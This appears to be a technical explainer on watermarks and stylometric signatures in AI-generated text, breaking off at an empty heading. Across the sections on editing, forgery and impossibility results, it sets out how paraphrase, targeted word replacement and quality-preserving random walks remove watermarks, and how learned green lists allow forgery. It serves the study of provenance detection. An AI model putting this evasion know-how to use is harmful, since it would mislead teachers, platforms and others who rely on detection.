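# How statistical signatures in AI text persist through human paraphrase and editing

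## What a statistical signature is and how it is detected

A statistical signature is any regularity in a text that makes it more likely to have come from a particular language model, or from AI at all. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can leave two kinds. A watermark is a signature that the model's provider adds deliberately by using a secret key to steer word choices, and whoever holds the key can check for it later. A stylometric trace is an unintended signature that comes from the model's habits of vocabulary, grammar and structure. Both consist entirely of which words appear and in what order, with no need for hidden characters or odd spacing, so anyone who rewords the text also alters the signature, knowingly or not.

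Text watermarks were mostly a research topic until recently. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), Google now watermarks Gemini's text, Anthropic is doing the same for new Claude models, and OpenAI is doing so for ChatGPT in the European Union, where the law now requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way. How much of a signature remains after someone rewrites the text depends on where it sits in the wording, which in turn depends on how a model writes a sentence.

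### How a model draws a word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 of them or more, by the count of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At each step the model takes in the text so far and computes a number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits l into probabilities:

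p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ exp(l_i)

The provider's software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This is why asking the same question twice usually produces two differently worded answers.

A language model sometimes has several plausible next tokens to draw from and sometimes effectively only one. In an example from Anthropic, "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "overcast" or "grey", with little difference to the reader. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits. "2 + 2 =" also leaves no choice, and most computer code leaves very little. Entropy measures how open the choice is. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of one bit, a 99-to-1 choice has about 0.08 bits, and a certain choice has none.

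A watermark needs places where the model can choose between several acceptable words. If a key favours "overcast" over "grey", or the reverse, a few hundred times in a long text, a pattern builds up without making the text worse for the reader. Where only "Mathematica" is correct, favouring another word would produce an error. Such forced passages also hold no evidence about who wrote them, because people and machines complete them identically. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the sentence about the quick brown fox as an example. Newer models may leave less room for a watermark. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) points out that larger models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further.

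### Green lists

The simplest watermark to follow is the one that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in January 2023. It works like this at every token:

1. Software combines the secret key with the preceding token, or the last few, in a hash function. The result is a number that looks random but comes out the same whenever the key and the tokens are the same.
2. That number seeds a shuffle of the whole vocabulary. A fraction γ of the tokens, often half, goes on a green list and the rest on a red list.
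3. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, and softmax turns the altered logits into probabilities.
4. The model draws its token from these altered probabilities. The new token then helps to decide the next pair of lists, which will be quite different.

The number of preceding tokens in step 1 is the watermark's context window. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a single token in their experiments and suggested two or three for a version with a secret key. With a window of one, an outsider could work out many of the lists by tabulating which words tend to follow which. A wider window makes that much harder but makes the watermark more sensitive to editing.

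Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by e², or about 7.4, so an even choice between a green and a red token becomes 88 to 12. A red token that had a probability of 99% still has 93%, so the model will write "Barack Obama" nearly every time, even when "Obama" is red. A stricter version that bans red tokens outright would forbid the name half the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe it mainly because it is easy to analyse.

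Detection is a matter of counting, and it does not require the model. The checker runs through the text with the key, rebuilds the green list at each position, and notes whether the token that stands there is on it. Someone who wrote without the key will hit the green list by chance, in a fraction γ of cases. If the text has T tokens and G of them are green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

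The z-score is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would give, divided by the standard deviation, which is the size of an ordinary chance fluctuation. In a text of 400 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance would give 200 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. If 300 are green, z = (300 − 200) / 10 = 10. The probability of a surplus that large in text written without the key is below one in 10²³. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their detection threshold at z = 4, which chance exceeds about three times in 100,000.

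Entropy enters the mathematics directly. Their main theorem uses a variant they name spike entropy, S = Σ p_k / (1 + c·p_k), where the constant c depends on γ and δ. The theorem says that a watermarked text will contain on average at least

γαT · S / (1 + (α − 1)γ), with α = exp(δ)

green tokens, where S is the average over the text. For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, a text made only of forced choices comes out at 50% green, the same as a text with no watermark, and a text made only of wide-open choices at 88%. Real text lies in between. News-like passages of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small model by today's standards, had an average S of 0.807. The theorem then predicts at least 142 green tokens, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted 159.5 on average, against the 128 or so needed to reach z = 4. They detected 98.4% of the passages.

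In one miss, the model was given the start of an Australian sports report and continued it almost word for word from its training data, including a quotation. It had effectively memorised the passage, so every next token was close to certain, and the score was −1.13. Another miss was a match report full of dates and times in a fixed format.

The count can also wrongly flag human writing that repeats a phrase. If the lists happen to make "Obama" green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name thirty times collects thirty green tokens from a single random assignment. Counting each repeated sequence only once prevents this error.

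### Replacing the dice

A green list changes the model's word probabilities. If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, "overcast" becomes more likely at that spot than the model made it. A second family of watermarks leaves the probabilities alone and changes only the source of the randomness the software uses to draw from them. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at an arbitrary place, instead of rolling a die. The game feels no different, but someone who later saw the list of moves and knew about pi could tell how the players had arrived at them.

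The idea goes back to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), who worked it out while on leave at OpenAI. For each candidate token w, the key and the preceding tokens together yield a number r_w between 0 and 1 that looks random. When several tokens are equally likely, the software simply takes the one with the highest number. For unequal probabilities it takes the token with the largest value of

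ln p_w + g_w, where g_w = −ln(−ln r_w)

The g_w follow a Gumbel distribution, so this is usually called the Gumbel method. An equivalent rule is to choose the token with the smallest value of −ln(r_w) / p_w. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.8. The two values are 1.16 and 0.56, so "grey" is chosen. In another sentence the key will give different numbers, and "overcast" may be chosen. Over all the numbers that could come up, each token w is chosen with probability exactly p_w. This is because −ln(r_w) / p_w behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p_w. Among several such events, the chance that a given one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. Here the rates sum to 1, so the chance that w comes first is p_w.

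To check a text, the key holder recomputes r for each token in it. In text written without the key, the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In watermarked text they tend to be higher, because a high r made a token more likely to be chosen. A common score adds up −ln(1 − r) over the text. It averages 1 per token in unwatermarked text and 1.5 in watermarked text where the model had an even choice between two tokens. An idealised watermarked text of 400 such choices would therefore score about 600, which is ten standard deviations above the 400 expected by chance (standard deviation 20), like the green-list text above. Where the model had only one possible token, the score still averages 1, so that token adds only noise.

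One weakness of the Gumbel method is that the key determines every random choice, so the same key and prompt always produce the same answer, and users lose the variety they expect from a chatbot. Most recent designs are meant to fix this. *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026) describes how Mistral, a French AI company, keeps a stock of hidden key sets and picks one for each request. OpenAI's method, textGrain, limits how much of the randomness the key controls, so that some real chance remains in every draw. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) presents it as a cross between green lists and the Gumbel method. Xiang Li, textGrain's first author, gave the Chinese journalist 樊 (2026) a simplified example, reported in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, in which the model is undecided between "warm" and "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%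 and the other half lower it to 30%, so any one key shifts the odds, but they stay even across all keys.

Dathathri and colleagues introduced Google's SynthID-Text, on which Claude's watermark is also based, in *Nature*. It chooses each token through a knockout tournament. In their illustration, the model draws eight candidates for the next token from its ordinary probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. The key and the last four tokens determine a mark of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary in each of three rounds. The candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher first-round mark advances, with ties broken at random. The four winners are then compared on their second-round marks, and the last two on their third-round marks. The final winner is added to the text. In practice, Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, with a shortcut for the computation.

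The score is the average of these marks over the text. Ordinary writing averages 0.5. When the model is evenly split between two words, the first round raises its own average to 0.625. Half of the time, both candidates are the same word, so the average stays at 0.5. The other half of the time, the winner has a mark of 1 in three cases out of four. Over 400 such choices, the first round alone would give a z of 5. Each later round adds less evidence because earlier rounds have used up part of the entropy. As long as each match has only two candidates, the probability of each word stays, on average, exactly as the model set it. Larger matches make the watermark stronger but reduce quality somewhat.

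In a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, Dathathri and colleagues found that users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by 0.01 and 0.02 percentage points, well within chance. Some writers still object to watermarking. In August 2026 a commenter asked Aaronson about a blog post that attacked Claude's watermark as a perversion of writing. Aaronson replied in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026) that the critic had missed the basic point, which is that a user cannot tell pseudorandom choices from truly random ones. That is correct for a single answer, but someone who sent the same prompt many times could notice a loss of variety, which is the reason for the repairs.

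### Traces that need no key

A stylometric trace is a by-product of what a model has learned, so it needs no added mechanism. The evidence for it comes from counting linguistic features. *Do LLMs write like humans?*, a study summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), gave six models 500 words of human prose and had them write the next 500. It then measured 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber, covering kinds of clause, parts of speech and rhetorical patterns. Models tuned to follow instructions used present participial clauses (", revealing a deeper problem") two to five times as often as people did, and turned verbs into nouns one and a half to two times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. Using the 66 features, a program classified texts as human or as the work of a particular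 model with 66% accuracy, compared with about 14% for guessing among the seven classes.

Repetition is also part of a statistical signature. In the corpora that *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares, models used a smaller range of words and phrases than people did. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the model texts and 870 times in the human texts. People also write the phrases that models repeat, so none of them is suspicious on its own.

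Models also differ from one another. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) plotted reviews by six models on a map that places similar texts close together, and each model's reviews formed their own cluster, although the experiment was about imitating particular human authors. The clusters support the same conclusion as a classifier's hit rate, but they are weaker evidence because maps of this kind can make groups look more distinct than they are.

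To build a classifier that detects the signature, a developer collects human-written and model-written texts and trains a program to tell them apart, using either measured features like Biber's or features a neural network learns on its own. The program then gives any new text a score. Readers do something similar, less systematically, when they become wary of a turn of phrase. Anthropic itself mentions the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly" as tells.

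Dathathri and colleagues note that classifiers can perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text and falsely flag writing by some groups, such as non-native speakers, more often. They also warn that the differences between AI and human text may shrink as models improve. A model can also hide part of its statistical signature when asked. When the research group Epoch AI had models imitate the style of given authors, the June 2026 versions of two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, failed to flag 10.1% and 10.8% of the passages, respectively.

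### What a match means

The two kinds of detector test for different things. A watermark check tests whether the words match one particular key. A match strongly supports a narrow conclusion, that the provider's model was probably involved at some point. Anthropic says its check cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and that the watermark does not identify a user or conversation. The absence of a match shows very little. A person or a different model may have written the text, the same model may have written it in a passage that left few choices of wording, or someone may have reworded the model's text since.

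A classifier measures how closely a text resembles the AI writing it was trained on. It can therefore detect output from models that carry no watermark, including those that people download and run themselves, where nobody can enforce one. However, its false-alarm rate has to be estimated from trials on human writing, and a rate measured on news articles may not hold for school essays. The rate for a watermark can be calculated, because human writers do not have the key and can match it only by luck.

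Watermarks and classifiers each work better in some conditions. *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) compared six watermarks with two classifiers on texts from six sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The classifiers did better on short texts, where a watermark has influenced few word choices. The watermarks were more robust to an attack that changed individual words.

Someone without the key can look for a watermark by sending a model many related prompts and checking whether its word choices shift with the preceding words as they would under a green list. But some words may simply be more likely after others in a model's ordinary output, and *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, concludes that such a pattern can be indistinguishable from a watermark.

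### From light edit to retelling

Rewrites vary widely in how much of the original wording they keep. Suppose a model writes, "The council postponed the reopening of the old bridge because engineers had found cracks in two of its supports."

| Rewriting | The sentence afterwards | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Light edit | The council delayed the reopening of the old bridge because engineers had found cracks in two of its supports. | Eighteen of nineteen words, in order |
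| Paraphrase | After inspectors discovered that two supports were cracked, the town put off opening the old bridge again. | The meaning and a few scattered words |
| Translation | Der Stadtrat verschob die Wiedereröffnung der alten Brücke, weil Ingenieure an zwei ihrer Pfeiler Risse entdeckt hatten. | The meaning and the order of ideas, none of the words |
| Summary | Cracks have delayed the old bridge. | The main point |
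| Retelling from memory | Apparently they still can't open that bridge, there's something wrong with the pillars. | The gist, in the speaker's own words |

A light edit leaves most of the original words in order, while a paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes much of the wording. Here, the longest run of words that the original and the paraphrase share is "the old bridge". A watermark check with a window of four tokens needs five tokens in a row to recognise even one of the original choices. A stylometric trace depends partly on single words and partly on sentence structure, so it could fade at a different rate. The German version keeps the sentence's structure, including the "because" clause, but has no words in common with the original.

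The order in the table is a rule of thumb, because a summary may copy a whole sentence unchanged and a person with a good memory may repeat a striking phrase exactly. It also matters who does the rewriting. A relay, meaning a person who passes on what a model wrote, adds their own habits, and a second model adds its habits and possibly its watermark. A translation by Claude carries Claude's mark whoever wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation.

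### Reading a detection result

Every detector described here gives a text a score and flags it if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of texts without the signature that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of texts with the signature that it correctly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. With a weaker nudge, δ = 1, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 76.7% of 506 watermarked passages at a threshold of z = 4 and 50.4% of the same passages at z = 5. No human text exceeded either threshold in that run, but the higher one gives more protection against false positives too rare to appear in a sample of 500 texts.

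That protection matters a lot when humans wrote most of the texts. If a model wrote 500 of 10,000 essays, a detector that catches 95% of AI texts would correctly flag 475. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 95 human-written essays, so one in six flagged essays would be flagged wrongly. At 0.1%, it would wrongly flag only nine or ten.

Length matters as much. The z-score grows with the square root of the length, so a text four times as long scores twice as high. The 400-token text with 75% green tokens had a z of 10, but a 40-token text with the same share has a z of only 3.2, which is below the threshold even though the watermark is equally strong. Aaronson estimated that a few hundred tokens would give a reasonable signal with an early prototype. A usable result therefore has to include the detection rate, the text length and the false positive rate. Mistral, for example,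 reports that its detector caught 91 to 95% of watermarked texts at 256 tokens and a target false positive rate of 0.1%.

Researchers often report a single figure instead, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random marked text higher than a random unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC needs no threshold, which is convenient but can also make a detector look better than it is. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a detection rate of only 50% at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 22% at 0.1%.

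## What theory predicts about survival under editing

For every watermark described so far, the checker adds up evidence token by token, so the effect of editing depends on how many tokens still carry evidence afterwards. If the watermark uses a context window, a token's evidence survives only if the token and every token in its window are unchanged. When a token in the window has changed, the checker rebuilds the wrong green list, and the token being checked is green only by chance. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) base their statistical model of editing on this observation in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*.

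### How editing dilutes a watermark

Suppose an editor replaces a fraction e of the tokens, picking positions at random, and the context window is h tokens long. The probability that a token and the h tokens before it all survive is

s = (1 − e)^(h+1)

On average, the surplus of green tokens shrinks to a fraction s of its original size. Tokens that have lost the watermark are green at the rate γ, as in text written without the key, so they add nothing to the surplus. The standard deviation in the z-score depends only on γ and the length of the text, which have not changed, so the z-score also falls to a fraction s of its original value.

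If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens in the earlier 400-token text (75% green, z = 10), a window of one token leaves 0.75² = 56% of the signal, and z drops to about 5.6, still above the threshold of 4. A window of four leaves only 0.75⁵ = 24%, and z drops to about 2.4, so a checker would no longer flag the text, although three quarters of its tokens are the model's own.

A longer text can make up for the loss. If editing cuts the signal to a fraction s of its original strength, the text must be 1/s² times as long to reach the same z, because z grows with the square root of the length. Before editing, this watermark reaches z = 4 in 64 tokens.

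| Context window | Signal left after replacing 25% | z at 400 tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4 | Share of 400 tokens an editor can replace before z falls to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed list) | 75% | 7.5 | about 110 | 60% |
| 1 token | 56% | 5.6 | about 200 | 37% |
| 4 tokens | 24% | 2.4 | about 1,140 | 17% |

These scores are averages, so a text with an expected z of exactly 4 falls below the threshold about half the time. Catching most edited texts therefore requires longer passages than the table lists. Google's SynthID-Text uses the four preceding tokens, so the bottom row's surviving share of signal applies to it, but its tournament-based watermark produces different scores from a green list.

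### Where real edits depart from random ones

People usually cluster their changes, rewriting one sentence and leaving the next three alone, and much more of a watermark survives this than survives scattered edits. Suppose the editor replaces the same 100 tokens out of 400 in four runs of 25. With a window of four, the watermark loses those 100 tokens and the four that follow each run, 116 in all. The z-score is then about 7.1, compared with 2.4 for scattered edits. The share of words changed is therefore a poor guide to survival without the number of separate places edited.

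Another difference, which weakens the watermark, is that edits fall mostly on words that have alternatives, which are the words that carry the signal. An editor improving a text has no reason to change "Mathematica" after "Principia" but may well replace "overcast" with "grey".

Li and colleagues tested random and worst-case edits on 400-token texts watermarked with the Gumbel method. Their setting made the model's choices quite predictable, so the watermark was weak even before editing. At a false positive rate of 1%, the usual score detected 87.8% of unedited texts and 64.7% of texts in which a random 5% of tokens had been replaced with dictionary synonyms. The dilution formula predicts nearly the same drop. For a window of four, 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the signal remains, which would lower the detection rate to about 65% if the scores follow a bell curve. Replacing the 5% of tokens that carried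 the strongest signal lowered the rate to 30.2%. Nobody can identify those tokens without the key, so an ordinary editor who changes 5% of the tokens should leave the rate between 30.2% and 64.7%, probably nearer 64.7%.

The formula isn't useful for a full paraphrase, because once clauses have changed places there is no fraction e to put into it. Detection then depends on how many short runs of words the two versions share. In the paraphrase of the bridge sentence, a detector with a window of one could still check "old" and "bridge", but with a window of four it could check nothing. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier tests often found such leftover runs in paraphrases, which is why researchers measure detection after machine paraphrase instead of deriving it.

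### The price of a fixed list

The top row of the table corresponds to Unigram, a watermark that Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*. Unigram drops the context window and uses one green list for every position in every text. An edit therefore weakens the watermark signal only at the token it changes, and moving a sentence to another paragraph doesn't weaken it.

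Zhao and colleagues' robustness theorem covers the worst case, in which the editor knows the green list and chooses every edit to lower z. It shows that z can fall by at most a constant times the edit distance divided by √T, where edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Each replacement can turn at most one green token red, which lowers z by 1/√(Tγ(1 − γ)), or 0.1 in the 400-token text, so 60 replacements can lower its z by at most 6, from 10 to 4. With a window of one, a single replacement can turn two green tokens red, so in the worst case 30 replacements might lower z by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues call Unigram twice as robust in this sense. With a window of four, 12 replacements might be enough.

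The constant in their theorem looks too small. For γ = 0.5, the theorem would guarantee a z of at least 3.75 after any 100 edits to this text, but turning 100 green tokens red leaves 200 green and a z of 0. A missing factor of 1/√(γ(1 − γ)) would explain the discrepancy. This does not affect the conclusion that a fixed list tolerates edits to a constant share of the text.

Zhao and colleagues concede that edit distance is the wrong measure for paraphrase, which can change almost all the wording while keeping the meaning. The theorem doesn't cover a text in which someone has recast every sentence. The watermark may still be detectable in the words that person kept, but there is no proof that it will be.

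A fixed list is also easier to learn. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) attacked a watermark with a window of one by querying a small model a million times and estimating the green lists that follow 181 common words. People could then use the estimates to write text that the detector classified as the model's. The AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, so the forgeries nearly always scored higher than genuine watermarked text. Unigram has only one list to learn, rather than one for each preceding word. A watermark is much less useful if outsiders can forge it. Zhao and colleagues accept the trade-off, arguing that exploiting a learned list is harder than it seems without access to the original model, and that a provider could change the list from time to time.

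Repetition also causes more false alarms with a fixed green list than with changing lists, because a common word such as "the" is green either every time or never. Zhao and colleagues' bound on false positives therefore depends on how varied the text is. They set their threshold at z = 6, and essays by people taking an English-language test scored well below it.

### Codes that tolerate errors

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) shows how to loosen the trade-off between surviving edits and hiding the pattern. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some symbols arrive wrong. This redundancy ordinarily gives the encoded messages a visible structure, but Christ and Gunn built codes whose encoded messages look random to anyone without the key.

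For each answer, the provider's software generates a fresh codeword and lets each of its bits influence the choice of one token. The checker reads the bits back from the text and tests whether they are closer to a codeword than chance would explain. Some bits will be wrong even before anyone edits the text, because when the context forces a particular word, that word appears whatever its bit is. But no bit depends on the neighbouring words, so replacing a word affects only that word's bit, as with Unigram. And because the codeword changes with each answer, there is no permanent list of favoured words for an outsider to compile.

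Christ and Gunn prove that, given enough text, detection survives cropping, random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half, and random deletions at any fixed rate below one. One half is the limit for substitutions because flipping half the bits at random leaves no trace of the codeword. The watermark's secrecy depends on cryptographic assumptions, chiefly that it is hard to recover a secret string of bits from many sums of its bits when some of the sums are wrong.

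Unlike those edits, a human editor's changes are not random. In *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, Golowich and Moitra (2024) add that the result on deletions requires the language model to behave like a noisy channel that flips each bit independently, which contradicts what linguists know about how earlier words shape later ones. Insertions are also difficult to handle, because one extra word shifts everything after it out of line with the codeword.

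Golowich and Moitra's watermark maps each token to a position in a hidden codeword, so the token carries the same information wherever it ends up. The watermark withstands a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if an adversary chooses them. The proof requires a large vocabulary and text whose average entropy is at least a constant fraction of the maximum. If the model had real alternatives for too few tokens, an editor could remove the watermark entirely by replacing just those tokens. According to *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), resisting an editor who can also consult the detector requires a stronger kind of code.

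These theorems are suited to light editing. Golowich and Moitra have in mind "honest" or "lazy" editors, who want to improve a text or have little time to disguise it, and they give replacing 5% of the words with synonyms as an example of editing at a constant rate. But the constant rate that the theorems allow may be small, and the proofs describe what happens as texts and keys grow longer. A teacher can't use them to determine whether a lightly edited one-page essay is long enough for the guarantees to hold.

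### A detector built for edited text

A provider can also leave the watermark as it is and improve the detector. The usual score for the Gumbel method sums −ln(1 − r) over the whole text, so each edited token adds noise. Li and colleagues' alternative, Tr-GoF (truncated goodness of fit), examines how the values of r are distributed. Without a watermark, 1% of them should lie above 0.99, 5% above 0.95, and so on. Tr-GoF compares the actual share with the expected share at every cut-off and takes the largest excess as its score, leaving out the few most extreme values, which make the result erratic.

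Suppose that heavy editing has left only a few strong tokens in a text of 400. On average, four values would exceed 0.99 by chance, with a standard deviation of two. If 14 do, the excess is five standard deviations. The same ten extra values would raise the ordinary sum by only about 46, or 2.3 standard deviations. Testing many cut-offs raises the chance of a false alarm, so Li and colleagues set the threshold by simulation.

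They also worked out the limits of any such test. Suppose that as the text length n grows, the share of tokens still carrying signal shrinks like n^(−p), and the total probability the model gives to tokens other than its top choice shrinks like n^(−q). Reliable detection is possible if q + 2p < 1 and impossible if q + 2p > 1. Tr-GoF works up to that boundary without knowing how much editing took place. Scores that add up the evidence need q + p < 1/2. With q = 0.4, for example, Tr-GoF works for p below 0.3, but a sum works only for p below 0.1. For 10,000 tokens, ignoring constants, this means Tr-GoF needs about 6% of the signal to survive, while a sum needs about 40%. When the probability outside the top choice doesn't shrink with length (q = 0), both conditions become p < 1/2.

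No test works once p exceeds one half, whatever the value of q, because the number of surviving tokens is then below the order of √n. This is the same inverse-square rule as in the dilution formula. Tr-GoF makes better use of the evidence that remains after editing, and in Li and colleagues' experiments it helped most when the edits had hit the strongest tokens, but it cannot recover overwritten choices.

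### When human and AI text overlap

The best-known argument that detection must eventually fail applies to any detector. It relies on the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between two sources' probabilities of producing a text from the same set. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. According to *Who Wrote This?* (2026), if a text is equally likely to come from either source, even the best detector errs with probability ½(1 − TV).

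At any threshold, the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. Sadasivan and colleagues average this limit over all false positive rates and obtain

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. If it is 0.5, none can exceed 0.875. Catching 90% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

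The mathematics is sound for any two sources, but the pessimism also depends on the premise that better models will imitate people more closely and so push TV towards zero. Sadasivan and colleagues call this intuitive but hard to establish, because nobody can calculate TV for real text. They found that larger networks came closer to the true distribution of an artificial language simple enough for an exact calculation. Larger versions of GPT-2 also came closer to ordinary web text when the researchers simplified the comparison by sorting the whole vocabulary into five classes. Those models learned only to imitate, whereas developers train chatbots further to follow instructions, and the resulting habits, such as the surplus of participial clauses, move their prose away from human writing.

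The premise fits watermarks even less well, because they are designed to make the model's text distinguishable. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can then be close to 1, but they argue that paraphrasing can lower it again. For human editing, the relevant total variation distance is between AI text that people have edited and text that people wrote alone, and the theorem does not estimate it.

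Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small TV makes detection slow but not impossible. If a detector sees n independent samples from the same source, the distance between the two possible collections grows towards 1 as n increases. To reach an AUC of ε when a single sample has a TV of δ, the number of samples needed is of the order of

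(1/δ²) · ln(1/(1 − ε))

For δ = 0.1, one sample allows an AUC of about 0.6 at best. Reaching an AUC of 0.95 would take around 300 samples, up to a constant factor. Chakraborty and colleagues are considering cases such as a social media account with a long history of posts. They also extend the result to dependent samples, such as sentences in a paragraph, and find that dependence raises the number needed.

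That helps a platform looking for bots more than a teacher with one essay. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) argues that the calculation assumes both distributions are known and the samples are independent, but a teacher does not know how each student normally writes. *Who Wrote This?* cautions that the error rate does not necessarily fall as a text gets longer, because the extra sentences may add little new evidence.

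Repeated rewriting could also increase the number of samples a detector needs faster than the detector can collect them. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) proves that the number of rewriting steps needed to come within a given distance of human text grows only logarithmically as that distance shrinks. If each step halves the distance, it also quadruples the number of samples a detector needs. However, the theorem applies to rewriting calibrated on human texts, and a person who goes over a draft once or twice does not follow that process.

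### Wandering away from a watermark

Zhang and colleagues distinguish weak watermarks, which need to survive only specified changes such as a limited number of edits, from strong ones, which nobody with limited computing power could remove without noticeably lowering the text's quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions, even if the key stays secret. Unigram and the codes above are weak watermarks, so this proof does not conflict with the results about them.

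The proof imagines an adversary who makes small random changes to a text and keeps only those that leave it at least as good. Three things have to hold:

- The adversary can judge the quality of any candidate text as an answer to the original prompt.
- A random change has a reasonable chance of preserving quality.
- Such changes can lead from any good answer to any other, and after enough of them the result no longer depends on the starting point. Mathematicians say that the random walk has mixed.

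Given these, the text at the end of a long enough walk does not depend on the key, because the adversary's changes don't depend on it. The detector will therefore flag that text no more often than it flags any unmarked text, which is the false positive rate. In the basic version of the theorem, the adversary succeeds with a probability of about half of one minus that rate. Under stronger assumptions, the probability rises to about one minus that rate.

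Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that the walk preserves quality but not meaning. If the prompt asked for an essay, the adversary may end up with a different essay that deserves the same grade. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what happens when someone passes on what a model wrote, because that person usually wants to keep the content.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. To see whether the walks mix, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one up to 1,000 times word by word or up to 100 times as a whole, and asked language models which answer the result came from. The models answered correctly in all 4,555 tests. This is good evidence that the walks had not mixed, but weaker evidence that watermarks last, because a text may still be recognisable by its plot or argument long after the pattern in its word choices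 has gone.

Judging quality was also difficult. The best automated judge had an F1 score of 77% against human verdicts, a measure that reflects both missed and mistaken approvals. Across three watermarks and seven ways of altering text, the walks removed the watermark in 26% of cases on average, and in about 10% after human reviewers excluded texts that had got worse. The reviewers were ten volunteers who saw at most 20 texts per combination. Zhang and colleagues had reported better results for the adversary in their own trials, with average detection scores below the usual threshold for significance and only a slight loss of quality. They also expected the first assumption to become easier to satisfy as models improve, and the judges in the 2025 tests were GPT-4o-generation models.

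The third assumption may fail even with better judges, because small changes that each preserve quality may be unable to turn one good text into another. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* by small steps, each of which has to leave a good story. Somewhere in the middle, the story would become a muddle. An adversary who allows brief dips in quality or makes bigger changes might still succeed.

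### A watermark that a weaker adversary cannot remove

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, by Christ, Gunn and colleagues, proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off a watermark in the sampling software, so Christ and colleagues put theirs in the model itself. They add a small random number to the bias of every token in the last layer, which makes some tokens permanently a little more likely and others a little less likely. The watermark resembles Unigram, but with preferences of varying strength instead of a green list. They could detect it in about 300 tokens of output.

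Removing the watermark from the model provably requires a far larger change than adding it did, by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the vocabulary size. For 50,000 tokens, the change would be tens of times larger, ignoring constants, and would ruin the model's writing. The proof assumes that the adversary does not know the original model, that their best guess of it is centred on the watermarked version, and that they can alter only the last-layer biases.

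Zhang and colleagues' adversary can recognise good text and search for it, while Christ and colleagues' adversary is uncertain what good text looks like. Both theorems can be true because they assume different knowledge, and Christ and colleagues cite the earlier impossibility result as their reason for limiting what their adversary knows. Their term "unremovable" refers to removing the watermark from the model's weights. The theorem does not cover a paragraph that someone copies from the model and rewords. That paragraph's watermark would fade roughly as a fixed-list watermark does, in proportion to the number of words replaced.

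## Experiments with machine paraphrase and translation of watermarked text

Researchers measure how much of a watermark survives a full paraphrase by generating several hundred watermarked passages with one model, rewriting them with a second, and running the detector on the rewritten text. They also run the detector on unwatermarked text, usually written by people, to measure its false positive rate.

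### Fragments that a paraphrase leaves behind

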